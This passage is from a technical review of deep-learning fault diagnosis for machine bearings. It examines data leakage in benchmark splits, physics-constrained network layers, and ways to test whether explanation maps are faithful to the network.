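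The windows are also very short. At 96,000 samples a second, 1,000 points last 10.4 milliseconds, about a fifth of a shaft turn at 1,200 revolutions per minute. The network therefore relies mostly on the ringing, which depends on the rig. A score of 99.91 per cent shows that the Laplace network can recognise these recordings, but it is little evidence of how well the network would work on another bearing.

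The problem cannot be fixed in the ten-class version of the CWRU task, which Chen, Wang and colleagues used. Its nine fault classes combine three fault types with three fault sizes, and each combination at the drive end comes from a single physical bearing. Diagnosing the fault is therefore the same task as recognising the bearing, and holding out a bearing for testing would remove its class from training.

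Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, showed how much it matters whether the training and test sets share the same damaged bearings. In this dataset, the same damaged bearings appear at every motor load, and the speed changes by only about 2 per cent between loads. Many studies nevertheless train at one load, test at another, and call the result adaptation to new conditions. Hendriks and colleagues merged the fault sizes into one class per fault type and location, then trained on one size and tested on another, so that the two sets contained different damaged bearings. Hendriks (2021), in *Vibrations-Based Machine Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives the accuracies, averaged over six pairs of training and test sets.

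| Network and input | New load, same bearings | New fault size, different bearings |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, spectrograms | 95.0% | 53.1% |
| WDCNN, spectra | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| WDCNN, raw signal | 90.6% | 36.2% |
| ACDIN, raw signal | 88.4% | 37.1% |

WDCNN and ACDIN are convolutional networks designed for bearing diagnosis under changing conditions. Random guessing among the seven classes would give an accuracy of 14 per cent.

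Hendriks also measured how much the bearings differ, using kurtosis, a measure of how spiky a signal is that equals 3 for ordinary random noise. For outer-race faults at the drive end, kurtosis stays between 30 and 34 across the three loads, but is 11.4, 3.2 and 36.8 across the three fault sizes. The recording with a kurtosis of 3.2 has almost no spikes despite the outer-race fault. A first layer designed on the assumption that faults produce sharp impacts would find little in that recording, so wavelet kernels might not have avoided the drop in accuracy.

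Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* that part of the fall occurs because splitting by bearing leaves fewer bearings to train on. They therefore kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test set. On CWRU, they trained a WDCNN on three recordings, one for each fault type, and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a window with the fault gets a higher score than a window without it. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The network scored 100 per cent on the same bearings at other loads and 63 per cent on bearings with other fault sizes.

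In that contrast, both the bearing and the fault size are new, but their Paderborn results do not depend on seeded fault sizes because they used only healthy bearings and bearings with real wear. They again tested the same trained networks in several ways.

| What the test windows share with the training data | Raw signal | Spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bearing | 54.3% | 61.3% | 77.0% |
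| Bearings, but not the operating condition | 86.9% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| Bearings and condition, but not the recording | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| The recording itself, at a later moment | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |

For the dispute about built-in designs, the ranking of the inputs within each row matters more than the fall in accuracy. The envelope spectrum does far better than the ordinary spectrum on new bearings. The ordinary spectrum does better when the test set contains familiar bearings under a new condition, and the two tie when there is more leakage. A researcher who compared inputs on a leaky split would therefore pick the wrong one or see no difference. Comparisons of first layers face the same risk, so an engineer cannot use the rankings in the WaveletKernelNet and TFN papers to tell which network would do better on a replacement bearing. Leakage lets a network score well by memorising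 individual bearings, and the constrained networks keep nearly all of an ordinary network's capacity to do that, so the rankings could be biased towards either kind of network.

These lapses occur in other studies too. Neupane and colleagues list 59 articles that use the CWRU data. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 bearing papers from 2025. Eight split the data randomly, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not report its method. None split the data by bearing, and most reported accuracy above 98 per cent.

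### New bearings, new speeds and noise

Tests with sound splits have so far mostly left out constrained layers, but they include systems that use physical knowledge in other ways. Vieira and colleagues compared WDCNN with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The forest's inputs were a few statistics such as kurtosis, plus the strength of the bearing's fault frequencies and their multiples in the envelope spectrum. On new CWRU bearings, the forest scored 85.1 per cent (area under the curve) and the best version of WDCNN scored 74.5. On the Paderborn data, the forest scored 69.8. WDCNN scored higher only with the envelope spectrum as its input (79.6); on the raw signal it scored 55.1.

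On a University of Ottawa dataset of 20 bearings that each went from healthy to badly damaged, the network scored higher than the forest even on raw vibration, 90.7 to 85.6. The pattern suggests that built-in knowledge helps when there are few bearings to learn from and matters less as their variety grows. However, the knowledge that helped concerned modulation frequencies and envelopes. SincNet and WaveletKernelNet supply neither, and TFN supplies the envelope but not the fault frequencies.

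*Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) addresses the question more directly. It compares a convolutional network on raw vibration with networks that first apply a fixed Fourier transform or short-time Fourier transform. These transforms resemble a time-frequency layer that training cannot adjust. The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed faults against false alarms in each class and averages the results over the classes. A perfect score is 1.

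| Change between training and test | Raw signal | Fourier | Short-time Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, new load | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| CWRU, new sampling rate | 0.242 | 0.175 | 0.373 |
| CWRU, new fault size | 0.245 | 0.305 | 0.247 |
| Paderborn, new operating condition | 0.553 | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Paderborn, artificial to real damage | 0.639 | 0.539 | 0.649 |
| Paderborn, new bearings | 0.343 | 0.257 | 0.254 |

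A fixed transform clearly helped in one case, when the sampling rate changed, and clearly hurt in another, when the operating condition changed. It did not help on new Paderborn bearings, where logistic regression on simple statistics beat all the networks with a score of 0.355. These scores come from single runs, and when Knap and colleagues repeated the best ones with three random starting points, the averages were never higher than the single-run scores and were sometimes slightly lower. The benchmark did not include learned constrained layers, so it does not show whether letting training move the bands would change the results.

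Giving a kernel physical meaning does not by itself make it cope better with changes of speed. Some designers expect it to, and *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* argues that ordinary kernels lack physical meaning and are therefore sensitive to the frequency shifts that a new speed brings. But after training, a Morlet kernel is as fixed as any other. If it passes a gear-mesh frequency of 1,000 Hz and the machine then runs 20 per cent faster, the vibration moves to 1,200 Hz but the kernel's band does not move. A wide band would tolerate the shift in either kind of kernel. Both kinds can also pass structural resonances, which do not move with speed.

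There is at least a direct comparison for noise. In the noisy locomotive-bearing test described earlier, Liu and colleagues' wavelet network beat the ordinary one by about 8 points, but its learned threshold alone could account for that lead. *FE-MCFormer* (2025) reports outperforming seven other deep networks under strong noise on two datasets, but it combines an adaptive frequency layer with a transformer and several other changes. *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* tests noise on CWRU at a single load and leaves other loads, speeds and datasets to future work.

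### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

*SincDPNet* (2026) offers a useful example from audio research. It describes a network that recognises bathroom activities from sound, tested in surroundings absent from its training data. Its designers compared versions that differed only in the first layer. Learned SincNet-style filters scored a macro-F1 of 0.651, the same filters with fixed bands 0.644, and a matched ordinary layer 0.615. The constraint did not lower the score here, and training the bands added almost nothing. But the fixed-band score varied by 0.046 over three random starts, more than the gap between the constrained and ordinary layers, so the apparent gain could be due to chance.

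The same design would work for bearings, with a few more versions of the first layer to each rule out one alternative explanation for a gain in accuracy.

| Rival explanation | Version to compare with the constrained layer |
|---|---|
| Greater depth | an ordinary layer in the same position |
| Longer kernels | ordinary kernels with the same number of weights |
| A better starting point | ordinary kernels that start as the same wavelets |
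| Removal of the phase (TFN only) | paired ordinary kernels followed by the same modulus |

All versions would share the backbone, the number of channels and the training windows. Each would get the same tuning budget, measured in both seconds and epochs, because the best learning rate for a wavelet's scale may not suit 255 separate weights. The researchers would publish the results of every run, or at least their spread, so that readers could distinguish a lower maximum accuracy from a few failed runs. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) rightly claims no accuracy benefit where its variants differ by about one standard deviation.

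The test bearings would have to be absent from both training and tuning. Vieira and colleagues consider the CWRU data poorly suited to such a test because it has only one healthy bearing at each end of the motor, and they recommend the Paderborn, Ottawa and Hanoi collections instead. They repeat each evaluation over 100 different divisions of the bearings, because a single division can give a high score by chance. On Paderborn, the best network's score had a standard deviation of 13 points across divisions, which is more than the gain reported for TFN on the aerospace bearing.

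Factories often do not record which bearing produced which signal. In that case, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting the data by sensor and keeping neighbouring sensors in the same subset, because each sensor also picks up vibration from the bearings beside it. If several machines are available, they advise holding out whole machines.

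## Which explanation is true to the network?

A network can diagnose faults well even when its published explanation is wrong, as with the dual-tree wavelet network of Liu and colleagues, so an engineer cannot use accuracy to judge whether an explanation is faithful. The engineer can instead test the explanation by changing the input. If a network relies on vibration near 3,900 Hz, changing that vibration should change its output, and changing vibration that the explanation marks as irrelevant should not. Much of the published evidence for built-in and post hoc explanations does not include this test.

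### What the first layer lets through

Chen, Wang and colleagues stated in advance that they would consider the built-in explanation in their Time-Frequency Network (TFN) "effectively confirmed" if the peaks in the trained layer's averaged response fell in the bands with the strongest vibration. They assume these bands carry most of the information in a dataset. By this standard, the chirplet kernels did best, with peaks that matched all four strong CWRU bands, and the Morlet kernels did worst, with a response that hardly changed in training.

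Yet the Morlet version was the most accurate of the three with every backbone in the paper's later test, which used networks with more channels than those in the response analysis. The two results are compatible. Each Morlet kernel starts at a different frequency, so the layer may already pass the bands the backbone needs before training changes any kernel's frequency.

The ordinary networks also cast doubt on this assumption. Their first layers emphasised only one band, which the paper takes as a sign that they extracted too little information. But most models classify these recordings, made at 12,000 samples a second, almost perfectly, so a network probably doesn't need to emphasise all four bands to do well on them.

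A more basic problem is that the response curve depends only on the weights of the first layer, so it shows which frequencies can reach the later layers but not which ones those layers use. Suppose the first layer passes both resonances of the CWRU outer-race fault, at 2.87 and 3.40 kHz. The curve would be the same whether the backbone used only the lower resonance or only the higher one.

A low point on the curve does not fully exclude a frequency, because some of the signal still passes and later layers can amplify it. With eight channels, for example, an STTF kernel has 15 samples, and its formula implies that its response 1,500 Hz from its centre frequency is still about 3 per cent of its peak.

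Judging an explanation by how well its curve matches the spectrum can also count against a correct one. On the planetary gearbox, the STTF response had peaks outside the strong bands, near 1.0 and 4.6 kHz. On the aerospace bearing, it had another such peak near 9 kHz, where the chirplet response also had a very small one. Chen, Wang and colleagues treat these peaks as a weakness. But if faint vibration at 9 kHz separates two faults, the peak there may be the most informative part of the curve.

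*Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) analyses these two matters separately in a network for brain signals. One analysis feeds the network random noise and takes the spectrum of each kernel's output, which describes the kernel as a filter. The other identifies the input frequencies to which the kernels are most sensitive. TFN's averaged response is an analysis of the first kind.

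### Planting the answer in the signal

Post hoc attribution maps are hard to check on a real machine. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* points out that there is no theoretically correct map to compare them with, so experts usually judge them by eye. Chen and colleagues therefore tested CS-SHAP, which scores pairs of carrier and modulation frequencies, on simulated signals. Every window contained two trains of decaying impacts and noise as strong as the signal.

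| Component | Carrier frequency | Modulation frequency | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 1.5 kHz | 50 Hz | all three |
| PH | random, 1 to 4 kHz | random, 20 to 200 Hz | healthy |
| P1 | 2.5 kHz | 100 Hz | fault 1 |
| P2 | 3.5 kHz | 125 Hz | fault 2 |

The researchers generated 5,000 windows per class, each 0.2 seconds long, and trained a convolutional network on 70 per cent of them. It classified the other 4,500 windows with 99.98 per cent accuracy, or about one error. They reasoned that a correct explanation gives P0 no credit, because every class contains it. The presence of P1 should count towards fault 1 and its absence towards the other classes, and the same should hold for P2 and fault 2.

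The researchers then compared six methods by eye. For a healthy window, they found the following.

| Method | What the map credited |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | coarse stretches of time, with no useful pattern |
| SHAP over time | the moments of some impacts, without identifying a component |
| SHAP over frequency | the absence of P1 and P2 |
| SHAP over time and frequency | the same, less sharply |
| SHAP over the envelope spectrum | the absence of P1 and P2 and the presence of PH |
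| CS-SHAP | the absence of P1 and P2 and, slightly, the presence of PH |

In describing the frequency version, the paper names P0 and P1 as the absent components, but P0 is present in every window, so it must mean P1 and P2. None of the four versions that use frequencies attributed any importance to P0. They also largely matched the planted logic on windows with a fault, while the two maps over time again did poorly.

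Chen and colleagues conclude that CS-SHAP agrees perfectly with the planted logic. But that logic describes how they built the signals, and the network may have learned a simpler rule that uses only some of the planted components. For example, it could ignore PH and report fault 1 when it detects P1, fault 2 when it detects P2, and a healthy machine otherwise. The frequency map would then be right to attribute nothing to PH, and the envelope map would be wrong.

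The network's accuracy is better evidence of what it used. A healthy window's random carrier falls within 50 Hz of 2.5 or 3.5 kHz one time in 15, so a network that checked only the carrier, to within 50 Hz, would misclassify about 100 of the roughly 1,500 healthy test windows. If it checked only whether the impact rate was within 5 Hz of 100 or 125 Hz, it would misclassify about 170. The real network made about one error, so it must have combined the two frequencies or measured one of them extremely precisely. This inference needs no attribution method, because the random component in healthy windows makes the cruder checks fail.

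Chen and colleagues also explained one CWRU outer-race window for three different networks. All three maps gave the 3.40 kHz resonance some credit. The 2.87 kHz resonance got almost no credit in the map for a simple fully connected network, little in the transformer's and clear credit in the ResNet's. The transformer and the ResNet both gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 100 per cent. If the maps are right, these two networks used the same signal differently, so comparing a map with the signal cannot show whether the map is faithful to the network.

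The paper nevertheless calls the ResNet map reasonable because the signal contains both resonances. It suggests that faint scores elsewhere in the transformer's map may be due to instability, although the transformer might use those frequencies. On a gearbox with a cracked tooth, the frequency map gave almost no credit to the carriers at 1.1 and 2.1 kHz, which the researchers call unreasonable. Shapley values must sum to the change in output, so the credit must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to other frequencies or to the phases. Finding where it went and altering that part of the signal would show whether the map was wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that validation in this field still relies on subjective human judgment.

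### Mey and Neufeld's critical evaluation

Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, used a different planted feature to test explanations for machines that change speed. Their signal is a sine wave whose frequency rises steadily, like vibration from an accelerating shaft. In one class, they cut off the wave's peaks at ±0.7, which adds vibration at multiples of the rising frequency. They also added two sine waves of constant frequency to both classes, to resemble structural resonances. A good explanation should highlight the multiples and not the constant-frequency waves.

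The networks took the spectrum at each speed as input, with frequencies either in hertz or in orders, which are multiples of the shaft rate. Both reached 100 per cent accuracy. Mey and Neufeld explained them with Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Global LIME, their own version of LIME. Global LIME replaces a frequency band throughout the dataset with the same band from the opposite class, whereas ordinary LIME alters parts of one window at a time.

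| Method | What it got right | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | highlighted the multiples and ignored the constant waves | highlighted regions with no apparent clue in the uncut class |
| LRP | highlighted the multiples | also highlighted the constant waves |
| Global LIME | highlighted the range above the rising wave and ignored the constant waves | gave only a broad band, and no explanation of individual windows |

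The researchers found that no method met all of their conditions. They concluded that LRP mostly reproduced the input with better contrast and gave no information about how the network worked.

Next they used recordings from an electric motor with weights attached to unbalance it. The networks were 99.66 per cent accurate with frequencies in hertz and about 98 per cent with orders. With hertz, Grad-CAM emphasised vibration that followed the motor's speed, while LRP emphasised vibration at constant frequencies. With orders, Grad-CAM's contrast faded and LRP clearly marked the first two orders. Each input had its own trained network, so differences between the networks may explain part of this reversal. But even for the same network, Grad-CAM and LRP would suggest different causes to an engineer.

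The planted clue in this study is also ambiguous. Cutting a sine wave of amplitude one at ±0.7 creates a component of amplitude 0.11 at three times its frequency, but it also weakens the original component to 0.81. A network could therefore separate the classes by the strength of the rising wave alone. Mey and Neufeld expected a good explanation to highlight that wave in the uncut class. When Global LIME left the wave out, they accepted the result, since the presence or absence of multiples of the wave's frequency is enough to separate two classes. Their reading is sensible, but it shows how much a comparison by eye depends on the judgment of the person making it.

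A more decisive test, left to future work, would be to remove everything the map marks as irrelevant and see whether the network stays accurate.

### Removing what the map ranks highest

Researchers in other fields already run tests of this kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two. The "comprehensiveness" test removes the top-ranked parts of the input and measures how far the prediction falls, and the "sufficiency" test keeps only those parts. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), which studies networks that read brain signals, removes parts in order of rank and compares the result with random removal.

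Suppose a network gives an outer-race fault a probability of 0.95. Removing band A lowers the probability by 0.50, band B by 0.30 and band C by 0.10, in any order, and removing band D has no effect. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the probability as bands are removed, so a lower score is better.

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | All four | Deletion score |
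|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Random, on average | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

For the first row, the area is half of 0.95, plus 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05, plus half of 0.05, all divided by four, the number of steps.

*Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) applies the random comparison to spectrograms of machine vibration. It hides parts of the spectrograms, chosen either by attribution or at random, and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes.

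Random removal is a weak baseline for vibration signals. The strongest bands often matter most, so a map that just copied the spectrum could beat it. A better baseline would rank the bands by power. If an attribution map cannot beat that ranking, an engineer could learn as much about which bands matter from the spectrum alone. TFN's averaged response needs the same comparison, especially because its designers validated it by its resemblance to the spectrum.

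The insertion test instead adds the top-ranked parts to an empty input, and a higher score is better. The two tests can favour different maps, because sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. When *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tried increasingly fine grids for its maps of photographs, the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The time-series method introduced in *TimeREISE* (2022) had the best average on both tests, but it ranked first on 13 datasets for deletion and on only two for insertion. An engineer comparing a narrow peak at 3,400 Hz with a broad band around it could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the test.

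Average Drop and Average Increase are related measures that multiply the input by the map and run the network again. If *Y* is the original score for the class and *O* the score after multiplication, *GMAR* (2025) gives the drop as

$$100\cdot\frac{\max(0,\,Y-O)}{Y}$$

Average Increase is the percentage of inputs for which *O* is higher than *Y*. If *Y* is 0.90 and *O* is 0.72 for one window, and *Y* is 0.80 and *O* is 0.88 for another, the drops are 20 and 0 per cent, so the Average Drop is 10 per cent and the Average Increase is 50 per cent. A low Average Drop should mean that the map kept what the network needs, but it does not show that the map explains anything. A map with a value of one everywhere leaves the window unchanged, so it gets a perfect Average Drop of zero.

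### Altered signals and unfamiliar inputs

All of these tests run the network on signals that no machine produced. Deleting the 3.40 kHz resonance from a CWRU outer-race window leaves an outer-race fault with one resonance instead of two, which the network never saw in training. Its output may change because the signal is unlike the training data, not because the resonance was evidence for the fault. Random removal has the same effect but does not fully control for it, since deleting a strong resonance alters a window more than deleting a quiet band.

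Filling the gap with real vibration reduces the problem. Mey and Neufeld swapped bands between classes because this gives more realistic examples than zeros or noise, and SHAP fills gaps from background recordings. The resulting combination can still be unlike the training data. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, which uses the same planted components as the CS-SHAP paper, reports that when P2 was swapped out of a fault 2 window, the probability of fault 2 fell sharply and the probabilities of the other classes rose indiscriminately. This is understandable, because a window with neither P2 nor another class's own component belongs to none of the three classes. The fall shows that P2 mattered, but the rise is little help in working out which components the network uses to identify the other classes.

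Another remedy is to delete the band from every recording and train a new network, so that the altered signals are no longer unfamiliar. This tests whether the data contain other useful evidence, but it cannot show what the original network used, because the new one can learn a different clue. If the original relied entirely on the 3.40 kHz resonance, the new network could use the one at 2.87 kHz and be just as accurate.

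### Randomised weights and agreement between methods

A simpler check keeps the same signal but replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. This test would be useful for maps that look like a copy of the input, as LRP's did in Mey and Neufeld's study. A map that changes with the weights may still be wrong, so the test cannot confirm that a method is good.

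TFN's averaged response fails this check if one randomises only the backbone, because the network's predictions would be no better than chance but the curve would not change. The curve still correctly describes the first layer, but it cannot fully explain the network's decisions.

Other researchers look for agreement between methods. *LiteInception* (2026), which diagnoses faults from aircraft sensor data, averages the scores from four attribution methods over 30 correctly classified samples per fault. It accepts a sensor as important only if all four methods rank it in their top five. Requiring agreement guards against errors specific to one method, but not against errors that all four share.

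Disagreement between methods also does not prove that one is unfaithful. In *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, the simpler masking and rescaling methods agree poorly with SHAP, mainly because they ignore vibration that is absent from the signal, but their results may be correct for the narrower question they are used to answer.

Decker and colleagues judged networks by the share of attribution at the outer-race frequency, which measures plausibility. This is legitimate if the maps are faithful. But that share would be a poor way to judge the maps themselves, because a faithful map of a network that relies on other evidence would score low.

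### One test on a constrained and an ordinary network

The closest published comparison of the two approaches applies one attribution method to two versions of a network. In *An explainable intelligence fault diagnosis framework for rotating machinery*, Yang, Karimi and Gelman (2023) added a penalty to the training loss of one version, without restricting the form of its kernels. The penalty applies when the last convolutional layer responds to parts of the input spectrogram that are weaker than the spectrogram's mean plus a tenth of its standard deviation. This pushes the network to base its decision on strong vibration. The ordinary version has the same layers but no penalty.

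They trained both versions on gears with five levels of surface pitting and on four conditions of the CWRU bearings. All the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy. They explained the networks with a smoothed version of Score-CAM, which multiplies the input by each channel's output and weights the channel by the network's resulting confidence in the class, so it needs no gradients.

| Data | Measure | Constrained | Ordinary |
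|---|---|---|---|
| Gears | Average Drop | 33.35% | 38.77% |
| Gears | Average Increase | 12.5% | 10% |
| Bearings | Average Drop | 0.47% | 28.99% |
| Bearings | Average Increase | 5% | 1.25% |

The constrained network did better on every measure, but only the difference in Average Drop on the bearings is large. Each test set had 80 spectrograms, so the difference between an Average Increase of 12.5 per cent and one of 10 per cent is only two spectrograms.

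The result suggests that a constraint can make post hoc explanation more faithful, which would be a good reason to combine the two. But part of the improvement may have come simply from keeping more of the signal. The constraint makes the last layer respond to strong vibration, so a map built from that layer will tend to keep strong vibration when it multiplies the input, and the confidence falls less. Yang and colleagues do not report how much of the signal each map kept, which would help separate the two effects.

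The researchers also say that the ordinary network's focus on weaker frequencies suggests its decisions are less valid. The network classified every test window correctly, so those frequencies evidently contained useful information, at least in this data. As they point out, noise can hide weak vibration more easily, but that affects how robust the network is. An explanation that reveals this weakness may still be faithful to the network.

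Chen's thesis, described earlier, compared attribution with the response of a time-frequency first layer, but did not test whether either explanation matched the network's behaviour. No published study seems to have altered the input to a fault-diagnosis network with wavelet or time-frequency kernels to test whether the layer's response or a post hoc attribution better predicts what that network does.

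### An experiment that would decide

*What Do Neural Networks Learn for TDOA Estimation?* (2026) tests explanations in a way that could also be used in fault diagnosis. It studies networks that estimate the difference between a sound's arrival times at two microphones. It uses gradients to score each frequency but treats these scores only as correlational. It then blanks out one frequency at a time, measures how much the error grows, and checks whether the growth correlates with the scores.

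For machine faults, researchers could train a TFN and an ordinary network with equally long kernels on simulated impacts, where they can set the carrier frequency and the impact rate separately. One training set would randomize the carrier frequency in every class, so that only the impact rate identified the fault, and the other would do the reverse. High test accuracy would then show which frequency each network had used, and a faithful explanation would have to reflect that frequency.

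The next step would be to train both networks on signals in which the carrier and the impact rate each identify the fault, as they do in the CWRU recordings. Nobody would know beforehand which one a network will use. The researchers would record what each explanation predicts, then change one frequency in the test signals while keeping the other fixed.

| Change to an outer-race window | If the network relies on the carrier | If it relies on the impact rate |
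|---|---|---|
| Inner-race carrier, original impact rate | diagnosis changes | diagnosis stays the same |
| Original carrier, inner-race impact rate | diagnosis stays the same | diagnosis changes |

The altered signals would be more realistic than signals with a band cut out, because they would still be trains of decaying impacts and a different sensor mounting could produce the new carrier. Testing with them would also be fairer than replacing single frequencies with background values, which would favor SHAP because SHAP calculates its scores that way.

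CS-SHAP could predict the outcome of both changes. TFN's averaged response contains no modulation frequencies, so it could predict only the effect of a new carrier, and a fair comparison of the two would start with carriers. Because the response is a single curve for the whole network, the researchers would compare it with the average effect of each change over many windows. They would use CS-SHAP's scores both for single windows and on average. The baseline for both methods would be a ranking of the carriers by power.

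If the response curve predicted the average effects as well as CS-SHAP, engineers could read the network's important carriers from its weights, without the many thousands of runs that SHAP needs for each window. If CS-SHAP did better, the researchers could compare CS-SHAP's accuracy on the TFN and on the ordinary network. That comparison would use kernels of known form to test whether a constraint makes attribution more faithful, as the results of Yang and colleagues suggest.

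## Do the explanations give engineers reason to trust a diagnosis?

A diagnosis deserves trust if it is probably right for the machine in question. An explanation helps if engineers who see it accept more of the right diagnoses and reject more of the wrong ones. Greater confidence alone does not show that an explanation helps, since people can also become more confident in wrong diagnoses.

In the user study reported in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants tended to be more confident in wrong predictions when the model gave more explanation. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) reviews 21 studies of trust, 17 of which used explanations. Only three measured trust in the explanation itself. One study found little difference in trust between real and placebo explanations.

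Expertise may not stop people from trusting an explanation that misrepresents the model. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) compares 22 students with 22 doctors. The students' trust depended on whether an explanation was faithful to the model, while the doctors' trust depended on whether it agreed with their medical expectations. If bearing specialists behave like the doctors, they will trust a map with a peak at 107.55 Hz even when the network used only the 3,900 Hz ringing.

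### Three uses for an explanation

To check an alarm, an engineer needs information about the signal window that triggered it. Post hoc attribution provides this, but the averaged response of a time-frequency layer does not, because it is the same for correct and false alarms. Some built-in designs also describe single cases. For example, Chen's prototype layer measures how far a sample lies from a typical example of each condition.

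An engineer can use both approaches to find a network that has learned the wrong cue. A constrained first layer shows which frequency bands reach the later layers, and attribution over many windows suggests which of those bands affect the diagnosis.

Built-in designs give engineers more reason for trust than post hoc explanations when a system needs approval for service. A reviewer can check a fixed property once, such as a kernel's frequency band or a printed logical rule, and it holds for every future input, whereas an attribution describes only the signal window it was computed for. But knowing what the first layer does guarantees little about the diagnosis, so approval still has to depend mainly on tests with machines the network wasn't trained on.

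### A frequency to check against the bearing

The Diagnostic Evidence Network (DENet), from *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, gives engineers a number they can compare with theory. It keeps an ordinary encoder (the main network) and adds two outputs to the fault class. One is a characteristic frequency in hertz, which should equal the ball-pass frequency for a fault or the shaft rate for a healthy bearing. The other marks the positions of impacts in the window. DENet is closer to the built-in designs because the meaning of these outputs is fixed before training, although its kernels have no prescribed form.

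Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+0.05\,L_{\text{freq}}+0.02\,L_{\text{impact}},\qquad L_{\text{freq}}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\frac{\hat f_i-f_i}{f_i}\right)^2$$

Here *f̂* is the predicted frequency, *f* is the correct one and *B* is the number of windows in a training batch. Dividing by *f* stops high frequencies from dominating. A 5 Hz error counts about 24 times as much for a healthy bearing turning at 25 Hz as for an inner-race fault at 123.68 Hz.

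The researchers trained each of four encoders on Paderborn recordings five times with the extra outputs and five times without them. BiLSTM and BiMS-Mamba are sequence models that read the signal in both directions.

| Encoder | Fault class only | With the extra outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 97.35% | 97.21% |
| Transformer | 97.63% | 97.46% |
| BiLSTM | 98.09% | 98.14% |
| BiMS-Mamba | 98.52% | 98.68% |

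There was no statistically significant loss of accuracy. With BiMS-Mamba, the predicted frequency was off by an average of 6.17 Hz for faulty Paderborn bearings and 6.10 Hz for recordings from Jiangnan University (JNU), which cover three shaft speeds.

An engineer can calculate the expected frequency for the diagnosed fault from the bearing's geometry and speed, then compare it with the frequency the network predicted. A large gap would be a reason to doubt the diagnosis. In one example, the network diagnosed an outer-race fault and predicted 74.63 Hz, which is 1.69 Hz from the theoretical value.

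The researchers used AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, to measure how well the gap flags errors. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis has a larger gap than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong diagnoses have gaps of 30 and 8 Hz and three right ones have gaps of 2, 5 and 12 Hz. The wrong diagnosis has the larger gap in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

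The frequency gap scored 0.970 on Paderborn and 0.871 on JNU. The network's confidence scored higher, at 0.983 and 0.969, and combining the two improved on confidence alone by at most 0.002.

When errors are rare, even a method with a high AUROC can lead to many unnecessary checks. On Paderborn, 230 of 18,032 fault diagnoses were wrong. A threshold on the gap that catches 95 per cent of these errors also flags about 2,150 correct diagnoses, while a threshold on confidence that catches the same share flags about 1,090.

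The gap may still be useful when the network is confident. The table covers fault diagnoses with confidence above 99 per cent.

| Frequency gap | Paderborn: diagnoses | Wrong | JNU: diagnoses | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 Hz | 15,960 | 7 | 1,382 | 1 |
| More than 10 Hz | 905 | 7 | 278 | 2 |

A rule that accepted every diagnosis above 99 per cent confidence would miss all 14 of these Paderborn errors. Reviewing the 905 diagnoses with a large gap would catch seven of them. The frequency comes from a separate output with its own training target, so it can be inconsistent with a confident fault label. The error counts are very small, though, especially on JNU.

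### What the frequency check misses

Because the two outputs share an encoder, both can be wrong for the same window. On Paderborn, the network classified 182 faulty windows as healthy, and its predicted frequency for such windows was usually near the shaft rate, as it would be for a healthy bearing. The check does not cover healthy diagnoses, so it misses all 182, which make up 44 per cent of the network's errors and are the most serious kind. It is better suited to catching false alarms. Of the 230 wrong fault diagnoses, 193 were inner-race faults diagnosed in healthy bearings.

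The predicted frequency is also weaker physical evidence than it appears to be from its unit. A Paderborn window lasts 16 milliseconds, enough for only about 1.2 outer-race impacts, so many windows do not contain a full interval between impacts to measure. The researchers presume the network uses other features, such as how quickly the resonance decays.

They tried to stop the network from memorising one frequency per fault by stretching or compressing about half the windows in time during training and changing the target frequency to match. But this also shifts the structural resonance, so the network could infer the correct target from the resonance without measuring the time between impacts. A real change of speed would alter the impact rate but not the structural resonance.

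JNU is a better test because its shaft speed really changes. Guessing the best single frequency for each fault would give an average error of 9.37 Hz. The network's error is 6.10 Hz, so it uses some information about speed. However, the windows overlap by half and the researchers split them at random, so the network may partly be recognising which recording a window came from. A prediction of 76 Hz could then be little more than a second classification expressed in hertz. Replacing the frequency output with a second fault classifier would show whether disagreement between any two outputs flags errors equally well.

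The impact positions need to be interpreted with similar care, because software produced the training labels by marking peaks in the signal's envelope, and healthy bearings have such peaks too. The output can direct an engineer to a burst in the waveform, but it does not show that the classifier used that burst.

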